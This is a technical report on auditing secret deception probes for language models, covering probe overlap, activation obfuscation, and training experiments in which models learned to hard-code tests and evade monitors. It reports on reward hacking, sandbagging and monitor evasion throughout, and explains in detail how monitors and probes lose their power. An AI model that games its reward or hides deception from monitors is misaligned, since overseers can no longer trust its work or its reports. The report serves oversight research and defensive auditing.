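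Hiding the current rule can multiply the firm's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, because people keep responding to old rules even after the firm has found the right one. If the firm switches rules after using one for a long time, the new rule outweighs the old in people's memory only after 7 rounds at γ = 0.9, and after 69 at γ = 0.99.

In other cases the multiplier is the largest number of starting positions from which people can end up looking the same, because the firm sees only where they end up. The proofs assume the worst possible sequence of people, a firm that learns without randomising, and an available rule that would classify everyone correctly after they had responded to it. Shao and colleagues therefore show how bad secrecy can be under these conditions, and its effect in a typical case may be much milder.

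### What carries over to probes

The audit theorems help an auditor catch a company that shows the auditor one thing and its users another. If a developer retrains its model to lower a probe's score and then releases that model, the auditor sees exactly what users get, so every canary would match. Canaries can therefore help against the substitution of a different model, but they cannot detect activation obfuscation. Even against substitution, they are harder to use with probes than with decisions, because a public product returns text and no activations. The auditor would need a source of true activations that the developer doesn't control.

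Private retrieval could still be useful when the developer computes the activations. The developer would run the model on a large set of texts, and the auditor would fetch some of the activations and apply its probe privately. An activation with 4,096 coordinates at two bytes each takes up 65,536 times as much space as a yes-or-no decision, so the largest database in the timing tests, 8 GiB, would hold about a million activations. Fetching a whole activation would also take longer than fetching a single entry. The developer wouldn't know which texts' activations the auditor had fetched, but it would still see all the texts.

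The proof that a known prior is useless applies only partly to probes. A platform audited for fairness can give any answers it likes, whereas an AI developer has to train a network that deceives and still passes the probe. Such a network may not exist if the set of probes is good enough, or training may not find it. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that a strong detector penalty can produce honest behaviour instead. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep a probe secret, but it does not prove that a published probe must fail.

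The price of opacity was positive in the loan example because the bank had raised its cutoff so high that most creditworthy applicants had to adjust their scores to pass. An honest model shouldn't have to adjust anything if the auditor sets the probe's threshold from the scores of ordinary clean replies. The problem could return if the auditor lowers the threshold to catch lies whose signal the developer may have suppressed, because more honest replies would then fail. A developer trying to fix this without knowing the direction could easily make the wrong adjustment, as the loan applicants did.

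The theory's reassuring result, that secrecy lets no extra unqualified people through, is also less certain to hold for probes. It holds for loans because cost limits an applicant's changes and the bank still reads the resulting score correctly. Training has no such limits, and drift can let a deceptive model pass a secret probe by accident. Training may also make the model more honest, whereas the theory assumes that people change only how they look.

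If an auditor runs repeated audits and publishes each direction after retiring it, the developer knows all the past directions, like the people in the model of Shao and colleagues, and may train against them. How much this weakens the current probe depends on how much its direction overlaps with the old ones.

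## Making the secret probe independent of the developer's probes

A developer with data similar to the auditor's can train a close copy of the secret probe without seeing it. A probe direction has to distinguish deceptive activations from honest ones, and the concept, model and data largely determine which directions do. A cryptographic key is secure against this kind of reconstruction because it is chosen at random, so knowing what it protects doesn't help anyone guess it.

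An auditor could also draw a direction at random. The cosine of two directions, which is their dot product when both have length 1, measures how closely they agree. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with any given direction, so the developer would be very unlikely to guess it. But the auditor would learn almost nothing from it. If the best direction has a d′ of 3 and scores vary equally in every direction, a random one has a d′ of about 3/64, or 0.05. At a 1% false-positive rate, it catches about 1% of lies, which is about what flagging replies at random would catch.

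Rebuilding a useful direction can cost very little. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched pairs of short stories, one showing a concept such as honesty and the other its opposite, and used the difference in average activations as the concept's direction. They did this for 1,036 concepts, starting from a one-sentence description of each, and the stories cost about $0.48 per concept. When they split a concept's stories in half and computed a direction from each half, the two directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995. A developer who followed the same method with new stories would probably get almost the same direction as the auditor.

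The auditor can also hide how it built the probe, but it has few good options. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The simplest kind detected deception with an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 when tested on text like its training data. Five kinds of probe at ten layers make 50 combinations, equivalent to a key of less than 6 bits, so a developer could train all of them.

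### What overlap costs

Suppose the developer's probe and the auditor's probe both start with a d′ of 3, and that scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let u and v be unit vectors along the developer's and auditor's probe directions, ρ the cosine of the angle between them, and m the vector from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. Then m·u = m·v = 3.

Now suppose the developer's probe has lost all its separation, through a change in m along u and nothing else. The new difference between the averages is m − 3u, and the auditor's probe has a separation of

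(m − 3u)·v = 3 − 3ρ = 3(1 − ρ)

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate started at 75% for both probes. The auditor's probe now has:

| Cosine with the developer's probe | Separation left | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 0.65 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 53% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |

The first row is the pair (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) from the beginning of the report. Even at a cosine of 0.65, the auditor's probe loses most of its recall.

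The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed with constant variance and that the change is only along the developer's direction. Real training changes many directions at once, so the real loss can be larger.

The assumption that both probes start out equally good matters most. If the auditor's probe starts with separation s and the developer's with k, the auditor keeps s − kρ, where ρ is the cosine between the probes. A low cosine may therefore be of little use if s is also low. With only eight stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues got directions that separated new stories fairly well (median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model), but two such directions had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. A tiny private dataset may therefore give the auditor a probe that differs from the developer's but starts with too little separation to benefit from the difference.

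A secret probe isn't independent of the developer's probes if their directions differ only because of sampling noise. If two noisy estimates have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of about √0.43, or 0.66, with the direction that unlimited data would give. A developer with plenty of data has that better direction. If its d′ is 3, the auditor's noisy version starts with a d′ of 3 × 0.66 = 1.98, and obfuscation that removes all the signal along the developer's direction reduces the auditor's d′ to zero. A low cosine helps only if the auditor's direction picks up some signal that the developer's direction misses.

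Overlaps with several known probes also add up. Suppose the developer has two probes at right angles to each other, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with the auditor's probe. If both lose all their separation in the same way, the separation on the auditor's probe falls from 3 to 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Comparing the auditor's probe with each developer probe separately would suggest that half the separation survives.

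### When no direction works

Keeping a probe's direction secret doesn't help if no direction works. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on removing a concept from activations, proves that no linear predictor does better than a constant that ignores the activations if and only if the two classes have the same average activation. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as the one that logistic regression minimises.

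One half of the proof shows that if all classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output for that class's average activation. Because the loss is convex, replacing every activation with its class average can't increase the expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gives every case the same output, which a constant predictor could also do.

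The same result follows from d′. A probe with direction w has a separation proportional to w·m, so if m is zero, the separation is zero for every w, including one the auditor has kept secret or trained on better data.

This also limits how much the auditor gains from choosing a probe at right angles to the developer's. Let m be (3, 3, 0), and let the developer use (1, 0, 0) and the auditor (0, 1, 0). Both probes have a d′ of 3, and their cosine is zero. If m changes only along the developer's direction, the auditor's probe keeps its full separation, but if the two averages become equal, both probes fail. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found five directions in Llama-3.3-70B, all at right angles to each other, that each distinguished truth from falsehood well across several domains. A single change that equalised the averages would defeat all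 five, so they are not independent defences.

The theorem covers less than it may seem to, because a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC, which depends on ranking, when the averages are equal (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). Suppose honest replies always score 0, while lies score −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a threshold of 5 catches 10% of the lies with no false positives.

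A non-linear rule can also use differences in spread. If both groups of scores average 0 but the scores for lies vary twice as much, an auditor who flags unusually high and low scores catches about 20% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate.

Averages can be equal over all lies but unequal for particular kinds of lies. If half the lies shift the score by +2 and half by −2, m is zero overall, but a probe trained on either kind alone has a d′ of 2 for that kind. The theorem also applies to only one set of activations at a time, so it doesn't cover other layers. An auditor worried about this case should change what the probe computes or which cases it compares, because another secret linear direction trained on the same cases at the same layer would not help.

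### Measuring overlap

Cosine is the easiest measure of overlap, but it gives every coordinate the same weight, even those that hardly vary. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) appear to overlap little, with a cosine of −0.28, but their scores have a correlation of 0.97 because the first coordinate dominates both.

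Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

w_A·Σw_B / (√(w_A·Σw_A) √(w_B·Σw_B))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It explained 98% of the variation in how well, measured by AUROC, a probe trained on one kind of truth worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so most of what the ordinary cosine compares has little effect on the scores.

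Low cosines between probes trained on similar data are weak evidence that the probes are independent. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained logistic-regression probes for toxicity, each on 500 samples from a different part of one dataset, and took their low cosines as a sign that the probes were diverse. But logistic regression can give weight to one coordinate just to cancel noise in another, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains. In that study, researchers trained each probe five times on overlapping data and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference between class averages. The underlying signal was therefore more stable than the weights, and the same could be true of the toxicity probes.

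Two probes' scores can be correlated even if their errors are unrelated, because both probes give lies higher scores than honest replies. On an equal mix of lies and honest replies, two probes with a d′ of 3 and unrelated errors have a correlation of 0.69. To find out whether the probes share errors, the auditor should calculate the correlation separately for honest replies and for lies.

The auditor can also count the errors that the two probes share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much two language models' mistakes overlap beyond chance, and the same idea works for probes. Suppose each probe misses 25 of 100 lies. If their errors were unrelated, they would miss about 6 of the same lies. If they miss 15 of the same lies, the auditor's probe catches only 10 of the 25 that the developer's probe misses. Its recall is 75% overall but 40% on those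 25 lies, where the auditor most needs it. With only 25 lies, the 95% confidence interval for that 40% runs from about 23% to 59%, so the comparison needs a large test set.

Comparing probes two at a time can miss overlap between one probe and a combination of others. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of overlap in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained a probe on each of seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's answers were correct. For each set, they then fitted the best combination of the other six probes' directions. It did worse than the probe trained on the set itself, so the six directions together did not contain all the signal. An auditor could run the same test with the developer's probes. If some combination of them performs as well as the secret probe, the secret probe probably adds little.

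The auditor can make all of these comparisons without revealing the secret probe if the developer hands over its own probes. If the developer refuses, the auditor can train stand-ins from public data with published methods and choose a secret probe that overlaps little with any of them. Either way, the auditor should use activations from the version of the model under audit, because training changes the overlap. Ying and colleagues tested probes for ordinary kinds of truth on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In Llama-70B, their AUROC was 0.74 before the model was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards.

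### Choosing the data and the concept

Training the secret probe on private labelled data barely changes its direction if the examples are of the same kind as the developer's. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and applied each pair to the same tasks. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different pairs.

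Scherbakov and colleagues made similar comparisons for their stories. They left out one language, one genre or one of the two language models that wrote the stories, and compared the resulting direction with one built only from the stories they had left out. The last column applies the overlap formula to each cosine, again starting from a recall of 75%:

| What differs between the two probes' data | Cosine | Recall left |
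|---|---|---|
| Tasks (Noël) | 0.9995 | 1% |
| Language of the stories (Scherbakov and colleagues) | 0.95 | 1.5% |
| Genre of the stories (Scherbakov and colleagues) | 0.92 | 2% |
| Language model that wrote the stories (Scherbakov and colleagues) | 0.87 | 3% |
| Framing of the prompts (Noël) | 0.37 | 33% |

These are ordinary cosines, so the recall figures are rough. Still, an auditor who writes private examples in a familiar style, even in another language, should expect a direction close to the developer's. Presenting the concept differently makes the secret direction more independent.

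But much of the difference between directions built from different framings may reflect only wording. Noël found that just 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. In the prompts used to test these probes, a classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions from the same prompts with the labels flipped at random, which removed any information about testing. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the scores that an earlier study had reported for its real directions.

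An auditor who uses an unusual framing to build the secret probe should run the same control, comparing the probe with directions built from randomly flipped labels. If the probe doesn't clearly outperform them, its low overlap with the developer's probe is no advantage.

The auditor can also define the concept differently than the developer does. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a concept's direction depends partly on what the researcher contrasts the concept with. A probe for deliberate lies and a probe for misleading omissions could both count as deception probes. When Azizian and colleagues compared their seven correctness probes, most pairs had cosines below 0.5. The exception was a pair trained on two similar sets of general-knowledge questions, with a cosine above 0.7.

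Training the secret probe on a different concept often makes it less accurate on the lies that matter. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes on three new kinds of dishonesty and found AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading tests, and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Probes trained on each new kind reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87, so the signal was present but the original probe had learned a direction that missed it. For sandbagging, under the equal-variance formulas, AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.87 correspond to recall of roughly 3% and 23% at a 1% false-positive rate.

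Broader training data can recover some of this accuracy. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55, while a probe trained on every kind together did well on all of them. But a developer can also train on everything it can find, and two broad probes may well end up with similar directions. The most useful private data therefore covers kinds of lie that the developer's probes weren't trained on, as long as the auditor also has reason to expect those lies from the model.

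### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the form

Each layer adds its own output to the activations it receives from the layer before, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. Moving the probe by one layer therefore probably adds little independence, and a layer far from the developer's is a better choice if the probe still works there. Bajwa and Poesio found that layer 12 of 32 was best for deception and layer 19 for sycophancy. Their deception probes worked almost equally well over a range of ten layers, so the auditor could use a layer several away from the developer's with little loss in performance, at least on familiar text.

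The auditor can also vary how the probe combines the activations of a reply's tokens. The average over all tokens carries partly different information from the last token alone, so choosing a different method from the developer may make the auditor's probe less dependent on the developer's. But the wrong choice can make the probe nearly useless. Bajwa and Poesio took the difference between average activations as the direction for sycophancy probes and tested them on a new subject, arithmetic. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe on the last token caught 20% of sycophantic replies, while the probe that averaged over all tokens caught 2%. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the evidence.

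Averaging gave a higher AUROC than logistic regression (0.77 against 0.69) for detecting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. The auditor therefore has to know where the evidence is likely to be before using an unusual kind of pooling for secrecy.

A non-linear probe offers a different kind of independence, because it can still work when the averages of the two classes are equal. One mildly non-linear example is the attention probe, which learns to compute a weight for each token from the activations, so its score is not a fixed linear function of them. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, it had an AUROC of 1.00 on the kind of deception it was trained on. On a set of role-played lies, its AUROC fell to 0.66, and it caught 5% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. A logistic-regression probe that averaged over tokens did slightly better on the same lies, with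 an AUROC of 0.71 and 8% caught.

This result gives no evidence that a more flexible probe is automatically better at catching unfamiliar lies, though it comes from one small model and a larger one might do better. Flexible probes also have more parameters, so they generally need more labelled examples, which an auditor working from private data may not have.

### Using several probes

Deception may be hard to capture with any one direction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that single-direction probes lost 20–40% of the signal, while probes using five or more dimensions recovered AUROCs above 0.90. Its explanation is that many cues, each weak alone, together distinguish lies from honest replies.

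How much the auditor gains from several secret probes depends on how far they share errors. If m probes each have separation d′, and the scores of any two have correlation r within each class, the average of their scores has a separation of

d′ √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r))

With a d′ of 2, one probe catches 37% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Averaging two such probes catches 69% if their errors are uncorrelated, but 41% if their errors correlate at 0.8. At that correlation, averaging ten probes catches 45%. Ten variations on one recipe therefore help much less than two probes that differ in framing or in the kind of lie they cover.

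Averaging is risky if obfuscation ruins only one probe. Suppose one of the two unrelated probes drops to a d′ of zero while the other stays at 2. The average then catches 18% of lies. The auditor would catch 29% by giving each probe its own threshold, set at a 0.5% false-positive rate, and flagging any reply that exceeds either. While both probes work, however, separate thresholds catch only 48%, compared with 69% for the average.

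An average of linear probes that use the same layer and pooling is itself a linear probe, so the theorem of Belrose and colleagues applies to it. To also protect against obfuscation that makes the average honest and deceptive activations equal, the auditor needs at least one probe in the set that is non-linear, uses another layer or focuses on a particular kind of lie.

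## Testing whether an unseen probe still works after training

The overlap between the secret probe's direction and the developer's only roughly predicts how training will affect the secret probe. The developer's monitor may also be a second language model that reads the replies, which has no direction to compare. An auditor therefore has to test the secret probe after training to find out whether it still works.

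In 2026 the research group Aether Research trained a model against one measure of cheating and tracked five others that it had kept out of training.

### One measure in training, five held out

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote short programs in the coding environment from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where it could cheat by hard-coding the answer to a single visible test. In runs where it did not cheat, it passed at most about 60% of tasks, so cheating earned more reward.

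The model earned 1 for passing the test and lost λ times a suspicion score between 0 and 1. (A small penalty for length also applied.) With λ at 1, a cheating program that passes earns 0.1 if its suspicion score is 0.9, and 0.8 if its score is 0.2. The model could raise its reward by solving tasks honestly or by cheating in ways that looked less suspicious. The researchers also tried a λ of 0.5 and a λ that rose from 0 to 1 during the run, because with λ fixed at 1 the model often didn't cheat at all.

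Four of the six measures were language-model monitors, which read the model's text and rate how suspicious it looks. Claude Haiku 3 was the weak monitor, with an AUROC of 0.90 on example programs, and DeepSeek-chat was the strong one, with 0.99. Each monitor had two versions, one that was given only the program and one that was also given the model's reasoning. The other two measures were linear probes. The researchers had trained one to detect deception in general and the other on human-written honest and cheating solutions to these tasks.

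The researchers fed each reply to a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B, asked it a follow-up question about whether the reply was cheating, and applied the probes to the frozen copy's activations. The probes never read the activations of the model in training, so if a probe got worse, it was because the text of the replies had changed.

Runs with no penalty served as controls, since a measure can get worse simply because the model starts writing different programs. Most measures lost a little separation in these runs. The researchers subtracted this loss from the losses in the other runs before attributing anything to feedback spillover.

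### Evaded and degraded

Aether's researchers distinguish two ways a measure can fail. A measure is evaded if cheating scores as less suspicious than it did before training, so a threshold set before training misses more of it. A measure is degraded if it has become worse at telling cheating from honest work, which the researchers measured with d′. A measure can be evaded without being degraded if honest work also scores as less suspicious after training.

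Take a probe with a d′ of 3 and a threshold set for 1% false positives. Honest scores average 0, cheating scores average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Training could shift the averages in several ways:

| What training does | d′ | False positives, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Recall after resetting to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
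| Lowers both averages by 1 | 3 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| Lowers only the cheating average by 1 | 2 | 1% | 37% | 37% |
| Raises only the honest average by 1 | 2 | 9% | 75% | 37% |

When the probe's average scores on cheating and honest examples both fall, the probe is evaded but not degraded, and a new threshold fully restores its recall. When only the cheating average falls, the probe is both evaded and degraded, and a new threshold does not help. When only the honest average rises, recall at the old threshold looks unchanged, so an auditor will miss the damage unless they also track false positives.

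To reset the threshold, the auditor needs only replies from the trained model that are known to be honest, but those labels have to be reliable. Suppose d′ is 3 and 5% of the supposedly honest replies are undetected cheating. Many of the cheating replies score high, so the auditor has to raise the threshold to about 3.85 to flag only 1% of the set. Recall then falls from 75% to about 20%, even though nothing is wrong with the probe.

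### What happened to each pair

The main comparisons cover only runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. The results depended heavily on which measure the researchers had trained against:

| Trained against | Did cheating look less suspicious? | Could held-out measures still separate cheating from honest work? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong language-model monitor | The model rarely fooled the strong monitor | Most got better at it |
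| Weak language-model monitor | Yes, to the other version of the same monitor, and mildly to the probes | The probes got worse |
| A probe | Sometimes, to the language-model monitors, but with wide error bars | All the language-model monitors got clearly worse, possibly more than the other probe did |

In this experiment, training against a strong monitor improved most of the measures that the model had never trained on, while training against a weak monitor was more dangerous to held-out probes. Training against a monitor therefore doesn't always harm a secret probe, and an auditor should ask which monitors the developer used and how accurate they were.

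The improvement may not last if a model learns to fool the strong monitor. For each pair, the researchers estimated how far the held-out measure's suspicion fell for each unit drop in the measure used in training. When training lowered the strong monitor's suspicion of cheating, the weak monitor's fell by at least as much. Training against the weak monitor had a small effect on the held-out measure. For example, if the weak monitor's average suspicion falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the general deception probe's might fall from 0.80 to 0.789. But the strong monitor's scores seldom moved further than from 1.0 to 0.9, so the estimate for training against it is a long extrapolation from small changes.

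Suspicion scores tended to fall together more than d′ did, though the researchers were unsure how seriously to take this pattern. If it is real, held-out measures are more often evaded than degraded, and auditors could recover many of them by resetting the threshold.

In one run, resetting the threshold would not have been enough. The researchers trained against the weak monitor that also saw the reasoning and held out the corresponding strong monitor. The strong monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. Under the equal-variance formula, recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 92% to 14%. The strong monitor still gave cheating high suspicion scores, but after training it gave honest programs high scores too.

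The probes did worse in the same run. Their scores for honest and cheating programs converged at a high level until d′ reached zero. An auditor who checked only whether the probes still flagged cheating would have seen nothing wrong. The weak monitors' d′ also fell to zero, but because they stopped rating any of the cheating as suspicious.

### How far the experiment reaches

Aether's researchers trained one model in one environment a few dozen times across several training conditions, so each pair has few runs and many of the error bars are wide. It is also hard to explain why a measure used in training sometimes lost less separation than one that was held out. The researchers say they couldn't have predicted whether training against a language-model monitor would help or harm a probe, or whether training against a probe would help or harm a monitor. The figures for particular pairs are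 therefore poor guides to other models.

The experiment also doesn't measure activation obfuscation. The frozen copy's activations could change only if the text did, so changes in the trained model's own activations couldn't affect a probe's score unless they changed the text. A probe that reads the trained model directly can be affected by changes in the text and by changes in how the model represents it. Aether's results cover changes in the text, and the representational drift in *The Obfuscation Atlas* is an example of the other kind.

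Keeping a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. Some held-out probes lost all their separation even though they contributed nothing to the reward, so keeping their directions secret would have made no difference.

### When training on a probe's score helped

Training on a probe can also improve a model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Two monitoring probes located factual claims in a long answer and flagged those likely to be false. The model then had to stand by each flagged claim, withdraw it or correct it, and two reward probes scored the attempt. The reward combined these scores with some checks on readability and relevance, but did not include the monitoring probes' scores. As in Aether's experiment, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model.

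The headline figure is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of it comes from running the probes alongside the finished model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections repair the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, reports that inserting corrections also cut later false claims by about a quarter in the untrained model. An auditor measuring the effect of training on the model should therefore use the 10% figure.

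The researchers measured that 10% drop without using the probes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, check the answers to 999 prompts kept out of training. The average number of false claims per answer fell from 17.5 before training to 15.8 after. The total number of claims per answer stayed at about 63, so the improvement didn't come simply from making fewer claims.

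But the Gemini procedure that graded the model had also supplied the labels for training the probes. If Gemini regularly labels a certain kind of true claim as false, the probes will learn the same mistake, the model will learn to avoid such claims, and its grades from Gemini will improve. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. An auditor would still do better to use a grader that had no part in training the probe.

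The monitoring probes worked almost as well after training as before. Averaged across three training runs, they caught 62% of false claims in the original model and 61% in the trained one, using the same threshold and each model's own activations. False alarms rose from 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. These probes weren't quite held-out, because they were used to choose the claims the model practised on, but their scores weren't part of the reward.

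The evidence about the reward probes is weaker. Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim. They took a majority vote on whether to withdraw or correct the claim, then used the probes to pick the best response of the winning type. About 55% of the results were successful whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's, so changes in activations made no visible difference.

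Picking from 32 responses helped less after training, however. It raised the success rate from 17% to 31% in the original model but only from 52% to 55% in the trained one. The success rates alone don't show whether this is because the trained model's responses became more alike in quality, leaving less to choose between, or because the probes became worse at ranking the new text, as in Aether's experiment.

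Goodfire, which calls the work "only a first data point", concludes that training changed the model's behaviour far more easily than its representations. The design doesn't really test this, because the reward never depended on the trained model's activations, so training put no direct pressure on them to change. A developer who scores the trained model's own activations creates that pressure and can't rely on this result.

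As a side effect, the training also made the model less likely to keep true claims that the monitoring probes wrongly flagged. The original model left these claims intact 37% of the time, and the trained model almost never did. The reward gave no credit for keeping a claim, so the model learned not to. An auditor would have found this change only by grading the false alarms separately.

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to stop models cheating, reports a larger benefit from a probe. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let wrong programs pass. Without intervention, the model cheated on 79% of test problems. When they penalized each answer that a linear probe flagged, it cheated on none of them in all three runs. They identified cheating with a full set of tests that the loophole didn't affect, so this measurement doesn't depend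 on the probe either.

Three successful runs are encouraging but don't rule out a high failure rate. Even if 63% of such runs failed, three in a row would succeed about 5% of the time. When the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, one of three runs ended in widespread cheating.

The size of the penalty also matters. In a run with a simulated monitor of 90% accuracy, a cheating answer earned 0.5 if flagged and 3.5 if missed. Since 10% of the cheating slipped through, it earned an average of

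0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5, which was less than cheating earned on average, so the model learned to cheat. The penalty in this run was 3, and at the same recall it would have had to exceed 3.33 to make cheating the worse option. A larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags honest work. The real probe was only 80% accurate during training but still prevented cheating, perhaps because it also responded to early signs of cheating, though the researchers hadn't established this.

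In runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first ten training steps and the last ten. More frequent cheating can lower accuracy even if the monitors are as good as before. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Its accuracy is 95% if the model never cheats and 75% if it cheats on 80% of answers. Auditors should compare d′ and recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because neither depends on how often the model cheats.

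### A before-and-after test

A developer that trains on a probe may therefore get a better model, a damaged probe or both. To tell these apart, the auditor needs a control run and measurements from before and after training.

The auditor should first run the probe on labelled replies from the model before training. Along with d′ and recall, it should record the average and spread of the scores separately for honest and dishonest replies, because it will need the averages later to distinguish evasion from degradation.

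The auditor needs about 330 dishonest replies from before training and 330 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 75% to 65%. The set of honest replies should be larger still. If the auditor uses 1,000 of them to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

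The control run repeats the training with the same data and number of steps but without the monitor's penalty. Suppose the secret probe has a d′ of 3 before training, 2.6 after the control run and 1.8 after the real one. Ordinary training then accounts for 0.4 of the loss, and the remaining 0.8 is an estimate of the feedback spillover. The developer can use this split to decide what to change, but the verdict on the model still depends on the full loss, because a probe with a d′ of 1.8 catches about 30% of lies whatever caused the drop.

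One control run may mislead, since runs that differ only in their random starting conditions can end very differently. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs either prevented cheating entirely or ended with the model cheating on 40–60% of problems. Because an average would hide this split, the auditor should also report the share of runs in which the probe would have failed to catch a dishonest model, a measure that Aether's researchers are considering for future work. If repeating all of a large model's training would cost too much, the developer could repeat only the stage that uses the monitor, starting from the same saved version.

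A control that changes the task as well as the penalty can't isolate the monitor's effect on a held-out probe. *Steering RL Training* includes a model trained in the same environment without the loophole. This run shows how a model performs when it has no opportunity to cheat, but the absence of cheating also changes training, so a difference in the probe can't be attributed to the monitor alone.

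After training, the auditor needs fresh labelled replies from the final model. Hidden tests can supply the labels for programming tasks. To label lies, the auditor has to create situations where it can establish that the model knows the truth. If the intervention succeeds and the model almost never cheats, the auditor may have to prompt it to cheat to get enough examples for testing the probe. These replies may differ from those the model would give when cheating on its own, so high recall on them is only partial evidence that the probe would catch unprompted cheating.

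If the auditor can run both the original model and the final one, it can find out whether the text or the activations changed:

| Replies written by | Activations taken from | What a loss of separation indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | (the starting measurement) |
| Final model | Original model | The text has changed |
| Original model | Final model | The final model represents the same text differently |
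| Final model | Final model | The combined effect, which is what the audit will face |

Aether's experiment used the second combination. An auditor worried about activation obfuscation needs the last two. In the third, the final model reads replies it didn't write, so its activations will lack any part of the signal that appears only when a model is composing a lie. The auditor should measure how much weaker the signal is in the original model when it reads replies it didn't write, and allow for that difference.

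The auditor then trains a fresh probe on the final model's activations, using the same method and number of examples as for the old one, and tests both on replies that neither was trained on. If both still catch 75% of lies, the old probe still works. If the old probe catches 30% and the fresh one 75%, the signal is still there but in a different direction, and the auditor can switch to the fresh probe. If both catch 30%, the signal that this kind of probe can use has shrunk, and the auditor should try another layer or a non-linear probe before concluding that the information is gone.

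An old probe's failure doesn't prove that the developer did anything wrong. If the direction moved by a similar amount in the control run, ordinary training is the likelier explanation. A fresh probe that works well may still miss kinds of lie that it wasn't trained on, so its success doesn't prove that the model is safe.

The auditor can also check whether the test itself works. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* studies monitors that read a model's written reasoning and warns that this kind of monitoring may be fragile under different training procedures. It proposes evaluations to track how well the monitoring works and shows that they catch simple models deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning. A probe auditor could similarly remove the signal from a copy of the model's activations and check that the before-and-after test detects the loss.

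### How often to measure

In Aether's runs, most of the measures that degraded did so over time, so a few checks during training could catch a decline early. A single measurement at the end can show that the probe has failed but not when, so it helps little in finding the cause.

Frequent testing requires many labelled replies, because each test needs new ones from the current version of the model. If the auditor wants 330 dishonest replies per test, 20 tests require 6,600. The auditor could use smaller samples during training and save the full test for the end, but the smaller samples would reveal only large declines in the probe's performance.

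More measurements also produce more false alarms. Suppose the auditor raises an alarm whenever a result is so low that a working probe would score that low only 5% of the time. Over 20 independent measurements, a working probe has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Waiting for two low results in a row cuts that chance to about 4%, but the auditor then reports a real decline one interval later.

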